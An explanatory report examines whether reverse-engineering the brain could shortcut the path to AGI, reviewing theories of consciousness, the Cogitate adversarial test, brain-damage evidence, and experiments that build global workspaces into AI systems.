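# Reverse-engineering the brain as a shortcut to artificial general intelligence

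## What is the proposed shortcut, and what would have to be true for it to work?

Reverse-engineering the brain is a long-standing proposal for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can learn and do most intellectual tasks about as well as a capable human, or better. To reverse-engineer a system is to use measurements to work out how it functions, well enough to build something that does the same job. The simplest version of the proposal aims to create AGI by finding the part of the brain that makes people conscious or intelligent and copying it into a machine.

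The brain attracts engineers because it already works. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) called it the only existing proof that human-level general intelligence is possible. The US National Academy of Engineering made reverse-engineering it one of its "grand challenges", according to *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*, a sceptical Scientific American blog post. James DiCarlo, a neuroscientist at MIT, urged government, philanthropy and industry to fund the work in *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain* (2018). The inventor Ray Kurzweil told O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, that he expected a functioning artificial brain in 2029. Jeff Hawkins said in The NonProfit Times' *NPO Launched For Neuroscience Sensorimotor* that he co-founded Numenta to reverse-engineer the neocortex and apply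 its principles to AI.

The Astera Institute, a research organisation that the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb founded in 2020, has recently begun funding the idea. It promised more than $600 million over ten years for a neuroscience programme led by Doris Tsao (Astera Institute, *Neuroscientist Doris Tsao joins Astera to lead its new neuroscience program*, 2025). It predicted that success would reveal the mechanism that generates conscious experience and provide "a new framework for AGI". Tsao's team is betting that the brain represents the world with elementary units and rules for combining them, much as a language has words and a grammar. The team plans to record neural activity on a large scale, guess the units and rules, and then write patterns into the brain to test whether its internal picture of the world changes as predicted. A few months later, McCaleb (2026) wrote in *Dileep George joins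 Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* that over $1 billion had been committed to the AGI side. His case there is milder than the claim that reverse-engineering the brain is a shortcut to AGI. He calls brain-inspired research underexplored and expects it to supply abilities that he thinks current systems lack, such as learning continuously and from a handful of examples.

### Neurons, genes and two kinds of consciousness

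The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals, and some 100 trillion connections between them, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025). When a neuron fires, an electrical pulse travels down a long fibre called the axon, whose tips release molecules called neurotransmitters. These cross a junction, the synapse, to the next neuron and make it more or less likely to fire. Slower chemical signals, called neuromodulators, spread more widely and change how neurons respond over seconds to minutes. Much of the argument about intelligence concerns the neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, which makes up 80 percent of the human brain, according to Kurzweil.

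A neuron is also a living cell with its own DNA. Gene expression is the process by which a cell reads a gene and makes the product it encodes, usually a protein. Proteins called transcription factors attach to DNA and raise or lower the expression of particular genes. They tend to work in pairs or groups, and the same factor can activate a gene in one type of cell and suppress it in another, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026). In bacteria, a single signal tends to turn a gene on or off, whereas human cells combine many signals and tend to adjust a gene's activity by degrees. Some of the DNA segments that activate or suppress a gene lie far away from it, as Chemistry World reports. Many of the proteins that genes encode regulate other genes and proteins. A regulatory network is a set of genes, proteins and signalling molecules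 that switch one another on and off or adjust one another's activity.

The word "conscious" in the proposal can refer to access consciousness or phenomenal consciousness. Access consciousness is the availability of information for report, reasoning and the control of action. For example, a driver who notices a red light can mention it, think about it and brake. Global workspace theory, a prominent account, links access consciousness to a limited channel that makes selected information available to many processes at once. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as what it is like to see the red. Alan Jasanoff of MIT, one of six researchers interviewed for the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, thinks that even a map of all the brain's neurons and their interactions would not easily explain phenomenal consciousness.

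A mechanism of access would clearly be useful to an engineer building a capable machine. A mechanism of experience would help only if experience contributes to intelligence. Astera's plans include both. The Astera Institute says McCaleb started its neuroscience arm "to understand and engineer consciousness", and Tsao's team hopes for a theory that predicts experiences. Even if Astera fully succeeded in understanding and engineering experience, it would still have to argue that this leads to AGI.

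### Three levels of description

David Marr, who studied vision, argued in 1982 that fully understanding any information-processing system takes three kinds of description. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* illustrates all three with his example of a cash register.

At the computational level, the description covers what the cash register computes and why. It adds, and addition suits a shop because the order of the items doesn't change the bill and an item that costs nothing doesn't change the total. At the algorithmic level, the description covers the procedure, which is to add the least significant digits first and carry if the sum exceeds 9. At the implementation level, it covers the wires and transistors.

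A shopkeeper with a pencil can run the same procedure on paper. A machine that counted up one cent at a time would print the same bill by a different procedure. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this property multiple realizability, meaning that a description at one level can be realized in more than one way at the level below. Knowing the hardware does not by itself reveal the purpose. Marr, quoted in the University of Basel's *Towards a Computational Model of Reality*, held that anatomy and physiology alone could never explain why the neurons of the visual system behave as they do.

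Some philosophers of science object that Marr's levels divide the brain's workings too neatly. They see the levels as simplified descriptions of one integrated mechanism, and think an explanation has to show how the parts produce the function at several levels together. Hardware also limits which procedures can run on it. A neuron, for example, can represent a quantity only with limited precision. This matters for the shortcut because a brain's algorithm might depend on brain tissue in ways that a cash register's algorithm does not depend on transistors.

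### Emulating, copying, borrowing

People who talk of reverse-engineering the brain may have any of three projects in mind, and Marr's levels help to tell them apart.

Brain emulation works at the level of implementation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines an emulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by running the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail. It calls a model that matches only the outputs a simulation. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none.

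Emulators copy nearly the whole brain, so they do not need to know which part matters. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons. But emulators do need to know how detailed the copy must be, which nobody knows. It may have to include particular proteins, the non-neuronal cells called glia, or neuromodulators. Zanichelli and colleagues regard the choice among such details as a central unresolved question of the field.

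Copying an algorithm means working out the procedure that some part of the brain carries out and running it on silicon. Hassabis and colleagues, all then at the AI company DeepMind, were interested in Marr's top two levels and called the physical mechanism "less relevant". They contrasted this with the Blue Brain Project, which set out to mimic the specifics of neural circuits. Copying an algorithm works only if somebody can describe what the brain is doing accurately enough for the copy to do the same.

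Borrowing a design idea requires far less, because the idea can be useful even if it is wrong about the brain. In dropout, a method for training artificial neural networks, only some of the network's units process each training example. Hassabis and colleagues trace the idea to the randomness with which real neurons fire. Dropout would still work even if biologists found that the brain uses that randomness for something else, or for nothing.

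The shortcut is to copy a particular mechanism from the brain. Only someone who expects to find that mechanism, describe it and transfer it to a machine has reason to think that AGI would follow from finding it. Emulation doesn't rely on any special part, and engineers who borrow an idea from the brain must still supply many other ingredients themselves.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument for the shortcut needs all of the following:

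1. An identifiable part or mechanism of the brain accounts for intelligence.
2. That part can be separated from the rest of the biology and still do its job.
3. People can find and describe it with methods that they have or will soon have.
4. A machine given it would be generally intelligent.
5. This is quicker than other ways of reaching AGI.

The first and fourth together make up the missing-piece assumption, which is that one thing in the brain accounts for intelligence and that adding it to a machine would give AGI.

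Advocates disagree about which part of the brain's workings to copy. Kurzweil told O'Keefe that the neocortex "all runs the same algorithm", which would make that algorithm the thing to copy. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscientist, suggested to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that AI researchers have neglected the brain's reward and loss functions, the signals that set a learning system's goals, though he did not claim to know the answer. Tsao's team is looking for a code. One of them may be right, but their disagreement suggests that nobody has yet identified the part to copy.

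One can also favour reverse-engineering without believing in a missing piece. DiCarlo compares human intelligence to a skyscraper built of algorithms, with reasoning on the upper floors and everyday abilities such as recognising a face in the basement and foundations. His own field, visual perception, is a single layer. If he is right, the first premise has to be replaced with a weaker one, that several mechanisms account for intelligence and engineers would have to find and combine enough of them. That could still lead to AGI, but it would look much less like a shortcut, since each layer is a research programme of its own.

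Copying the right mechanism from the brain would produce general intelligence only if that mechanism is enough on its own. Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist, argues that DNA encodes a process of growth that puts information into the brain's wiring before learning begins. In the summary accompanying Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* (2022), he doubts that anything close to human-like intelligence is possible without such a process. On his account, researchers would need to reproduce the growth process rather than copy the finished design.

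Unlike the other claims, the claim about speed compares the brain route with its rivals. The main argument for it is that studying the brain would shorten the search for a working design. Hassabis and colleagues reason that the space of possible designs for a general intelligence is vast and that working designs are probably very rare in it, so studying the one known example should save time. DiCarlo likewise pictures engineers without brain data as hunting for a needle in a haystack, though in 2018 he described the two routes as still in a race. Thomas Naselaris, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, told Quanta Magazine that AI is a matter of "discovering new routes to intelligence" and not of re-creating human biology. If one of those routes reaches general intelligence first, the brain route will not have been a shortcut, even if every other premise is true.

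The definition of AGI affects this comparison. *AI versus the human brain* (Stone, 2024) describes AGI as an AI that could think like a human, and distinguishes scientists who want that from technologists who only want a hard problem solved. Requiring AGI to think like a human would favour the brain route from the start. This report defines AGI only by what a system can learn and do, which doesn't favour any route in advance.

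### The objection from regulatory complexity

The best-known biological objection is that a piece of brain depends partly on its surroundings to function, so an engineer who copied the piece alone would leave out some of what makes it work. How a neuron responds to a signal depends on which proteins it contains and what state they are in. These depend on the cell's regulatory network, which itself responds to neighbouring cells, to chemical signals from farther away and to the cell's own history. Biologists can't calculate all these influences from a list of genes, so they have to establish them by experiment, and they have done so for only a small fraction.

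In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (2010), the biologist PZ Myers sharply criticized Kurzweil for estimating the complexity of the brain's design from the size of the genome. Myers used the example of RHEB, a small protein of 184 amino acids. RHEB activates one protein complex, which triggers the production of other proteins, and inhibits a second, related complex. Nobody could have deduced this from RHEB's structure, so researchers had to alter one protein and measure what happened to the others. A cell contains tens of thousands of proteins, and Myers saw no way, even in principle, to calculate all the interactions of a single one with the rest.

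Part of Myers's complaint is out of date. He pointed out that biologists could not yet predict how a protein folds from its sequence, but AI systems now predict the structure of almost any known protein with high accuracy. Folding was a first step in his argument, though, and the rest does not depend on it. He also argued that a program able to compute all of a protein's interactions from its sequence would still not be enough, because it would lack the state of the other proteins in the cell and in adjacent cells, and of the signalling proteins in the surroundings.

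If the objection is sound, it counts against two of the premises, that the important part can be separated from the rest of the biology and that people can soon find and describe it. Intelligence could still have a single mechanism, even if that mechanism can't be separated from its surroundings, and a machine with that mechanism could still have general intelligence. The objection bears on speed only indirectly, because other approaches can advance during the years spent untangling proteins.

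Myers was attacking a plan to simulate all the functions of a brain, starting from its genome. His objection applies to a plan to copy an algorithm only if the algorithm cannot be described or run without the regulatory detail. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, denies this in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. He grants that the brain probably does some useful things in ways that are practically inscrutable, but argues that people can still work out what useful thing a circuit does, and why it is useful, and write ordinary computer code that does the same. In the cash register example, this means one can learn to carry the digit without understanding the transistor. Byrnes is most confident about this for the neocortex. He is much less confident for the brainstem and hypothalamus, where an instinct may have survived because it helped in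 500 situations and hurt in 499, and there may be no simple description of what it computes.

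## Is there a part of the brain that produces consciousness, and does intelligence depend on it?

Copying the source of consciousness could lead to AGI only if researchers can single out that source in the brain and a machine that had it would become more intelligent. Neuroscientists still disagree about where consciousness arises, and some leading theories attribute it to a way of operating that many regions share, which would leave no single part to copy. The case that intelligence depends on consciousness is stronger, but it covers only access consciousness, which means having information available for reasoning and guiding action.

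### Two theories and where they point

Global neuronal workspace theory starts from the observation that the brain does most of its work without awareness. Specialised circuits recognise faces, parse sentences and keep the body upright. At any moment, though, a person can talk about a little of the information these circuits process, hold it in mind and combine it with other thoughts. The psychologist Bernard Baars attributed this to a shared channel, which he called the global workspace.

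Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the neural version of global workspace theory that they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. Their workspace is a network of neurons with long axons that connect distant regions. They are found throughout the brain but are densest in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and in parts of the parietal and temporal cortex, farther back. When a stimulus is strong enough to reach awareness, activity jumps after about 250 milliseconds into a sustained state that spreads across the network. Workspace theorists call this jump ignition. A weaker stimulus causes only a local wave of activity that soon dies away. At the threshold, the same stimulus sometimes causes ignition and sometimes doesn't. The workspace also has a limited capacity, which would explain why people absorbed in a task can fail to notice someone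 in a gorilla suit.

Dehaene and Naccache argue that being conscious of something means having that information in the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less". They see no reason why a machine couldn't do the same, and they think the special long-axon neurons are largely irrelevant to whether it could. If they are right, an engineer should copy the pattern of information flow, and the tissue that carries it in people doesn't matter much.

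Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory is about experience itself rather than what experience is for. According to the theory, a network is conscious to the extent that it influences itself as a whole, in ways that can't be reduced to its separate parts. A quantity called phi measures this. Tononi and his colleagues think that phi probably peaks in a "hot zone" towards the back of the cortex, and that consciousness does not require the prefrontal cortex. As *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience* (Aru, Larkum and Shine, 2023) explains, they also hold that software has no real causal power of the relevant kind. On this theory, an engineer who ran the hot zone's algorithm on an ordinary computer would reproduce its computation without producing consciousness.

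Aru and colleagues point out that consciousness disappears under general anaesthesia or in deep sleep while the anatomy stays the same, which is a problem for any search that looks only for a location. Even the responses of primary sensory areas can look the same. They favour an explanation involving certain large neurons in the cortex, which receive signals about the outside world at one end and signals from elsewhere in the brain at the other. Anaesthetics uncouple the two ends, so the neurons still fire but the internal signals no longer affect their firing. A perfect wiring map of the right region might therefore look the same in a conscious brain and an unconscious one.

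### The Cogitate test

For years, supporters of each theory ran their own experiments, and the results often depended on the methods they chose. The Cogitate Consortium brought supporters of both theories together with neutral researchers to agree in advance on predictions and on what would count as failure. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the outcome in Nature, in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

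The study had 256 participants. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, which locates brain activity well but tracks it slowly, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields and times activity precisely. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. All of them watched faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each visible for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and looked out for a few rare targets. In any block of trials, half the images belonged to categories that were irrelevant to the task, which helped the researchers separate the activity that accompanies seeing an image from the activity that accompanies responding to it.

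| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | Prefrontal activity distinguished faces from objects, but carried no information about which face or object it was and little or none about which way it faced. | Posterior activity revealed both category and orientation. Adding prefrontal data did not improve the readings. |
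| How does activity change while an image stays on? | The theory predicts a prefrontal burst when the image appears and another when it vanishes. The second burst was missing. | The theory predicts posterior activity that lasts as long as the image. The electrodes recorded this for category, but not for orientation. |
| Which regions synchronise? | The theory predicts a brief link between prefrontal and visual areas. It was missing on the agreed measure but appeared on an exploratory one. | The theory predicts a lasting link within the posterior cortex. The researchers found only brief links. |

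The missing second burst was the strongest evidence against workspace theory. A person's experience clearly changes when a face is replaced by a blank screen, so the workspace should update. None of 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded the predicted pattern. The method was probably sensitive enough, because 123 of those electrodes responded when images appeared, and electrodes in visual areas responded when images disappeared. The most direct evidence against integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchronisation, since the theory ties consciousness to how a network is connected. This evidence is weaker, because only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The lasting activity that did support the theory was also sparse, with only 8 of the 53 face-selective electrodes responding for as long as the face remained.

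The experiment cannot show that the posterior cortex is enough for consciousness, although supporters of integrated information theory took the results as evidence that it is. Every image was plainly visible, so the researchers compared one conscious sight with another and never compared seeing with not seeing. If a computer can tell from activity in a region that someone is looking at a face, the region carries information about the face, but the experience may still arise elsewhere. Ferrante and colleagues say they set out to challenge the two theories, not to find the neural basis of consciousness.

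They also point out that theorists can respond to bad results by changing the proposed location and keeping the mathematical or computational core. Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, two senior consciousness researchers, think this flexibility is a general failing of grand theories. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, quotes their complaint that negative findings turn into "implementation problems". Whether or not that criticism is fair, a theory whose proposed location can change gives an engineer little guidance about which part of the brain to copy.

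In *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues (2026) had people play a video game while faces and objects occasionally appeared in the background. On a third of the trials, the game paused and players said whether they had just seen something. The researchers trained a classifier on those trials to infer what players had probably seen on the rest. Two stages of brain activity, about 220 to 270 and 320 to 550 milliseconds after an image appeared, accompanied seeing it, whether or not players had to report it. A later wave called the P3b, which workspace theorists had often treated as a mark of conscious access, appeared only when players had to report. This suggests that some of the older evidence for the workspace was evidence about reporting. But the second stage is late enough to be compatible with some version of the theory.

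Other tests will intervene in the brain or target a single theory's most unusual claims. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to manipulate the prefrontal cortex of monkeys and mice directly, which could show whether it is necessary for consciousness and not merely active. The INTREPID project tests integrated information theory against two rivals that treat perception as prediction. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes one of its experiments, which tests whether differences in connectivity distort the space that people see even where neurons are inactive. Another tests whether a target that has faded from awareness reappears sooner when people move their eyes towards it than when the same image moves across their still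 eyes. Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) published the plan for that experiment in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* while data collection was under way.

This work is slow because the field has more than two dozen theories, and each such project compares only a few of them over several years (*Methodological issues in consciousness research*).

### People with missing or damaged brain regions

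Brain damage can also show which parts of the brain consciousness can survive without. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that helps coordinate movement, holds about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, yet people can live without it. In 2015 Feng Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman in China whose cerebellum had never formed. She had learned to walk late, was unsteady on her feet and slurred her words, but she was plainly conscious and could talk with her doctors.

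So the number of neurons can't be what matters. Supporters of integrated information theory explain the case by noting that the cerebellum is made up of many similar parallel circuits that exchange little information, which would keep phi low. Workspace theorists don't count the cerebellum as part of the workspace, so the case favours neither theory.

Damage to the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive most signals from the eyes, can leave people blind in part of their visual field. Some of them can still point to a light there, or tell which way it is moving, much more often than chance, while insisting they are only guessing. Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues named this ability blindsight in the 1970s. In 2008, Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported on a man who had lost the area on both sides of his brain but walked along a cluttered corridor without hitting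 anything.

Blindsight suggests that normal visual experience depends on the primary visual cortex. But the experience may arise elsewhere, with this area only passing on signals that other regions need. The philosopher Ian Phillips disputes that blindsight is unconscious, arguing that people with it have faint, degraded conscious vision and are reluctant to call it seeing.

The hardest cases to interpret are children with hydranencephaly, who have fluid where most of the cerebral hemispheres should be. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, usually survives. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker spent time with several of these children and their families, and in 2007 described the children as awake and responsive. They smiled and laughed, fussed when something displeased them, and seemed to prefer certain people and tunes. Merker concluded that the upper brainstem can support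 a basic form of consciousness without the cortex.

Sceptics reply that smiling and crying may be automatic, and the children cannot describe what, if anything, they experience. Many of the children also have some remnants of cortex, and a brainstem that develops almost alone may take on work that it doesn't do in other people. *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness* (Dolan, 2026) reports a more recent and different argument for the brainstem, made by two neuroscientists. They point out that electrical stimulation of the cortex can produce flashes or noises but hardly ever pain, and they infer that raw feeling starts lower in the brain. This evidence is suggestive, but a crude pulse at one spot may fail to reproduce whatever pattern of cortical activity pain involves.

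Even if Merker is right, copying the brainstem would be a poor way to achieve intelligence. The children he described have profound intellectual disabilities and generally don't learn to speak. If they feel, a brain can have feeling with very little general ability, so the mechanism of feeling would not be enough to make a machine intelligent.

### Does general skill depend on conscious access?

In *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) asked whether there is any basis for the way machines in science fiction often become self-aware and dangerously clever at the same time. They limited the question to access consciousness and defined intelligence as the ability to learn new skills with little experience, prior knowledge or built-in preparation. They argued that three theories of what access consciousness does each describe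 something that would help an agent learn an unfamiliar task.

Global workspace theory describes a workspace where information from separate circuits comes together in a common format. An agent with such a workspace can combine abilities it acquired for other purposes. Attention controls what enters the workspace, and working memory keeps it there while the agent uses it.

According to information generation theory, conscious experience is the output of an internal model of the world, which the senses normally constrain. The same model can run without the senses, as it does in dreams. An agent with such a model can learn by imagining actions without carrying them out. Part of the evidence comes from a patient with brain damage who could not report seeing a slot but could turn a piece of mail to the correct angle and post it through the slot. The patient failed when the experimenters hid the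 slot before the patient acted. Juliani and colleagues infer that the patient had lost both visual awareness and the ability to maintain a model of the scene, and that the two are linked.

According to attention schema theory, the brain also keeps a simplified model of its own attention, and awareness is the content of that model. When someone looks at an apple, their brain represents both the apple and the fact that they are looking at it. Having this model should make it easier to redirect attention when the task changes.

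Juliani and colleagues think that people use all three mechanisms together in mental time travel, which is imagining oneself in the past or future. Rats replay routes they have run and rehearse routes they are about to run. People can imagine places they have never been and actions they have never tried, such as flying a rocket to the moon, and can prepare for them without practice. On this account, each mechanism is necessary but not sufficient for mental time travel, and a machine capable of it would be more generally intelligent than one that could only replay its past.

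The argument makes a good case that conscious access is useful, but the agreement among the theories is weaker evidence than it seems. Juliani and colleagues chose theories that give consciousness a function, and left out integrated information theory because it generally makes no claim about function. The theories they kept therefore connect consciousness to useful abilities, as expected. All three also describe how people learn flexibly, and another kind of system might do it differently.

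Another test of whether intelligence depends on consciousness is how much people can do without awareness. They can do a lot, including recognising faces, parsing sentences and reaching accurately for objects whose appearance a visual illusion has distorted, as Dehaene and Naccache note. The limits are less clear. In 2012 Asael Sklar and colleagues reported that people could solve short arithmetic problems without being aware of seeing them, but Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the data in 2018 and found the evidence generally weak.

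These findings count against the idea that complex processing needs awareness, but they fit the narrower claim that awareness matters when people have to retain information and use it in a new way. The patient with the mail could act on the slot right away but couldn't remember it long enough to act later. People with blindsight usually use what their eyes detect only when pressed to guess.

The evidence linking access to flexibility is partly circular, however. Researchers mostly decide whether someone is aware of something by asking them, and answering a question is itself a flexible use of information. People who can't use information flexibly will therefore tend to count as unaware of it, even if they experience it.

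Much of human ability also lies outside the workspace. The workspace shares the results of seeing, remembering and understanding speech, so it is only useful to a system that can already do those things. An engineer who copied it perfectly would still have to supply the abilities it connects. This is a problem for the missing-piece assumption, even though the workspace is probably the best candidate for a missing piece that consciousness research has produced. Researchers have built workspaces into AI systems, and have found something similar inside a language model that nobody designed to have one.

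### Does experience itself do any work?

Even if conscious access makes people more intelligent, nothing follows about phenomenal consciousness without a premise connecting the two. Juliani and colleagues decline to add one. They rely on a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers, who imagined a "zombie" that behaves exactly like a person but has no experience. If such a being is possible, everything people can do could in principle happen without experience.

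The thought experiment shows less than they claim. They write that phenomenal consciousness "by definition" has no functional role, but being able to imagine a zombie doesn't tell us how real brains work. Human brains may do some of their thinking by means of conscious experience, while a different system could get the same results without it. In the cash register example, experience might belong to the implementation and not to the procedure. That would make it optional for building AGI.

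One possible connecting premise is that access and experience are the same thing, which is close to Dehaene and Naccache's position. If it's true, experience does contribute to intelligence, but engineers don't need to look for it separately, because they would get it by building the right kind of access.

Seth, Block and Tononi (2026), in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, sharply distinguish intelligence from consciousness and argue that intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, objects that they define intelligence so broadly, as "doing, or performing functions", that it includes any ability a psychologist could measure. He thinks researchers should test which functions accompany consciousness and whether any of them need biological detail. He argues that if overlooked biology matters for experience,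 it might matter equally for planning or imagination.

AI systems now prove important new theorems, and nobody knows whether they experience anything. Either machines can do some of the most demanding intellectual work without experience, or engineers produced experience without first discovering how the brain does it. Both possibilities weaken the case for trying to reach AGI by finding the source of experience. Mathematics is only one part of general intelligence, however, so experience could still matter for another part.

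In his 2021 book *The Hidden Spring*, the neuropsychologist Mark Solms argues that the basic form of consciousness is feeling, that it arises in the upper brainstem, and that it helps an animal decide what to do. An animal has many needs, such as food, warmth and safety, and can't attend to all of them at once. Reflexes are enough in familiar situations, but in unfamiliar ones the animal has to judge how well things are going as it acts, and Solms thinks it does this by feeling. Through hunger or fear, it senses which need is most urgent and whether its latest attempt is making matters better or worse.

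Juliani and colleagues acknowledge that this work may bear on how animals evaluate things, but they leave the question to others. Solms supplies the premise their argument lacks, because he holds that feeling contributes directly to coping with new situations. But a thermostat already measures how far a room is from its set temperature, and a program can rank several such errors and act on the largest. To show that a machine needs feeling, Solms would have to identify something feeling does for an animal that such a ranking could not do.

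## Does building a theory of consciousness into a machine make it more intelligent?

Researchers have built global workspaces into AI systems to test whether a theory of consciousness offers a shortcut to general intelligence. Some of these systems work better with a workspace than without one, but it is much harder to show that the workspace does what the theory describes. The most striking example so far is a workspace that formed inside a language model without anyone designing it.

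### Workspaces by design

In 2022 Anirudh Goyal and colleagues connected the modules of a neural network through a shared workspace, so the modules didn't have to exchange messages in pairs. The modules competed to write to the workspace, and all of them could read the result. Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai had proposed a related design in 2021, in which a workspace translates between networks that specialise in different kinds of data, such as images and text. VanRullen and others later used such a workspace to let an agent perform a task using one kind of input after learning it from another, and to chain simple operations into longer ones. Juliani and his three co-authors, who had argued that conscious access helps with unfamiliar tasks, also helped to add a workspace to an agent in a realistic simulated environment.

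He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, credit designs like these with gains in coordination, generalisation and transfer. But they point out that the designers judged their workspaces by overall performance and by ablation (disabling a component to see what stops working). These methods can show that a workspace helps, but not how it helps. An extra channel between modules might be useful even if it works nothing like the one in the theory.

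Phua (2025) removed components from small agents one at a time in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* The agents moved around a grid, saw brief cues and had to report them later. They had a workspace with four memory slots, and some also had a self-model, which condensed the workspace's contents and the agent's intended action into a short summary. The self-model is based on higher-order theories of consciousness, according to which a state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state.

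Removing the self-model barely changed the agents' accuracy, which went from 88.5 to 88.2 percent, but their confidence no longer indicated whether they were right. With the self-model, an agent was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one 92 percent of the time. Without it, the figure was 50 percent, which is chance, because the agent gave almost the same confidence every time. Phua compares this to blindsight. Removing the workspace reduced accuracy far more. When agents had to remember two cues, those with all four workspace slots reported both correctly 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 28.1 percent for those with two slots and zero for those with none.

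Much of this follows from how the agents were built. Phua sent the cues only through the workspace, so agents without one never received them. That includes the comparison agents, so we can't tell from their low scores whether a workspace is better than an ordinary memory. Likewise, the part of the agent that set its confidence received input only from the self-model. The experiment confirms that each component worked in these agents, but not that an agent needs that component to perform the same function.

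Less predictably, the workspace also spread errors. When Phua added random noise to the slots, agents that had a workspace but no self-model fell from 100 to 75 percent accuracy with noise at only 4 percent of the normal signal. At 10 percent they were close to guessing. The part that chose actions read directly from the slots, so nothing filtered out a corrupted message before the agent acted on it. Training the agents with noise did not help much. Agents from the self-model design still scored above 80 percent when the noise was half as large as the signal. They stayed robust even when Phua switched the self-model off, so something other than self-monitoring in their design or training must have contributed.

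### Who does the computing?

Suppose a network has two modules connected by a workspace. One module stores who is holding each object, and the other stores where each person is. The network correctly answers "Where is the football?" but fails when an engineer cuts the channel between the modules. A natural conclusion would be that the workspace works as intended.

He and Wu distinguish two ways that one module can use a message from another. The message might contain the name of the person holding the football, which the second module then looks up in its own memory. They call this recombination, and it is the computation that global workspace theory describes. In what they call relay, the first module works out the whole answer and the second only repeats it. A network that relays can be just as accurate as one that recombines, and cutting the channel between the modules harms both, so neither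 result shows that a network is recombining.

Their solution is to transplant a message from one story into another. In the first story, Jeff is in the room with the football, and Bill is at the hospital. The second story puts the football in the kitchen with Bill. He and Wu run the network on the first story but swap in the message that the first module produced for the second. There are three possible answers:

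| What the second module does with the message | Where it places the football |
|---|---|
| Ignores it and answers from the first story | Room |
| Relays the answer to the second story | Kitchen |
| Recombines the name "Bill" with its own record of where Bill is | Hospital |

"Hospital" is the wrong answer to both stories, so it is hard to explain unless the second module used the message to look something up.

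He and Wu first tried the test on small networks they had built either to relay or to recombine, and it classified all 4,096 cases correctly. They then applied it to AFGW, a language model with 6.9 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards. AFGW's modules can communicate only through a workspace, and its training rewarded only the final answers. Four versions of the model answered 98 percent of new two-step questions correctly. After a transplant, they gave the recombined answer in 97 percent of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4 percent before.

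The researchers also found that the message worked by changing which person's record the second module looked up. When they left the transplanted message in place but restored the original lookup, the original answer came back in all but one of the 2,048 cases.

A workspace can therefore perform the function the theory assigns to it. But when He and Wu trained two networks with identical architectures on different data, the networks learned to work differently. Both answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly, and both failed without the workspace. One network relayed the first module's answer in 511 of 512 cases, because its training had scrambled the second module's records and only the first module could find the answer. The other network recombined information from its modules every time.

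In another design, one module could read all the facts, and the system barely used the workspace. Cutting off the messages left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct, and transplanting a message changed none of the answers.

Ablation can also make a workspace look less important than it is. When He and Wu gave the modules a second route for exchanging information, switching off the workspace made two trained models lose only 22 and 6 of 512 answers. Transplants still moved 76 and 134 of their outputs to the recombined answer, so the models were using the workspace even though they could mostly do without it.

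Copying the architecture of a workspace doesn't necessarily copy its function. Whether the network learns that function depends on its training data and on whether it has an easier way to get the answer. AFGW recombines facts partly because its designers split them between modules and blocked the routes that bypassed the workspace. Its world also contains only four objects, four people and four places, so its success is weak evidence about general intelligence.

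### Modules in name only

The workspaces in these experiments at least carry messages. In *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined a publicly available AI agent system that was described in its documentation as having 25 cognitive mechanisms, including a global workspace, mirror neurons, a dopamine system and a thalamic filter, named after a relay structure deep in the brain. For each mechanism, they traced what the code calculated and whether the result could affect the system's output.

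None of the 25 modules affected what the system did next. Eighteen had no way to do so, and four more only added decoration to the output, such as a label in front of a reply. Two discarded or faked their results, and the last sent a request to a language model without including any of the seven results it had just calculated.

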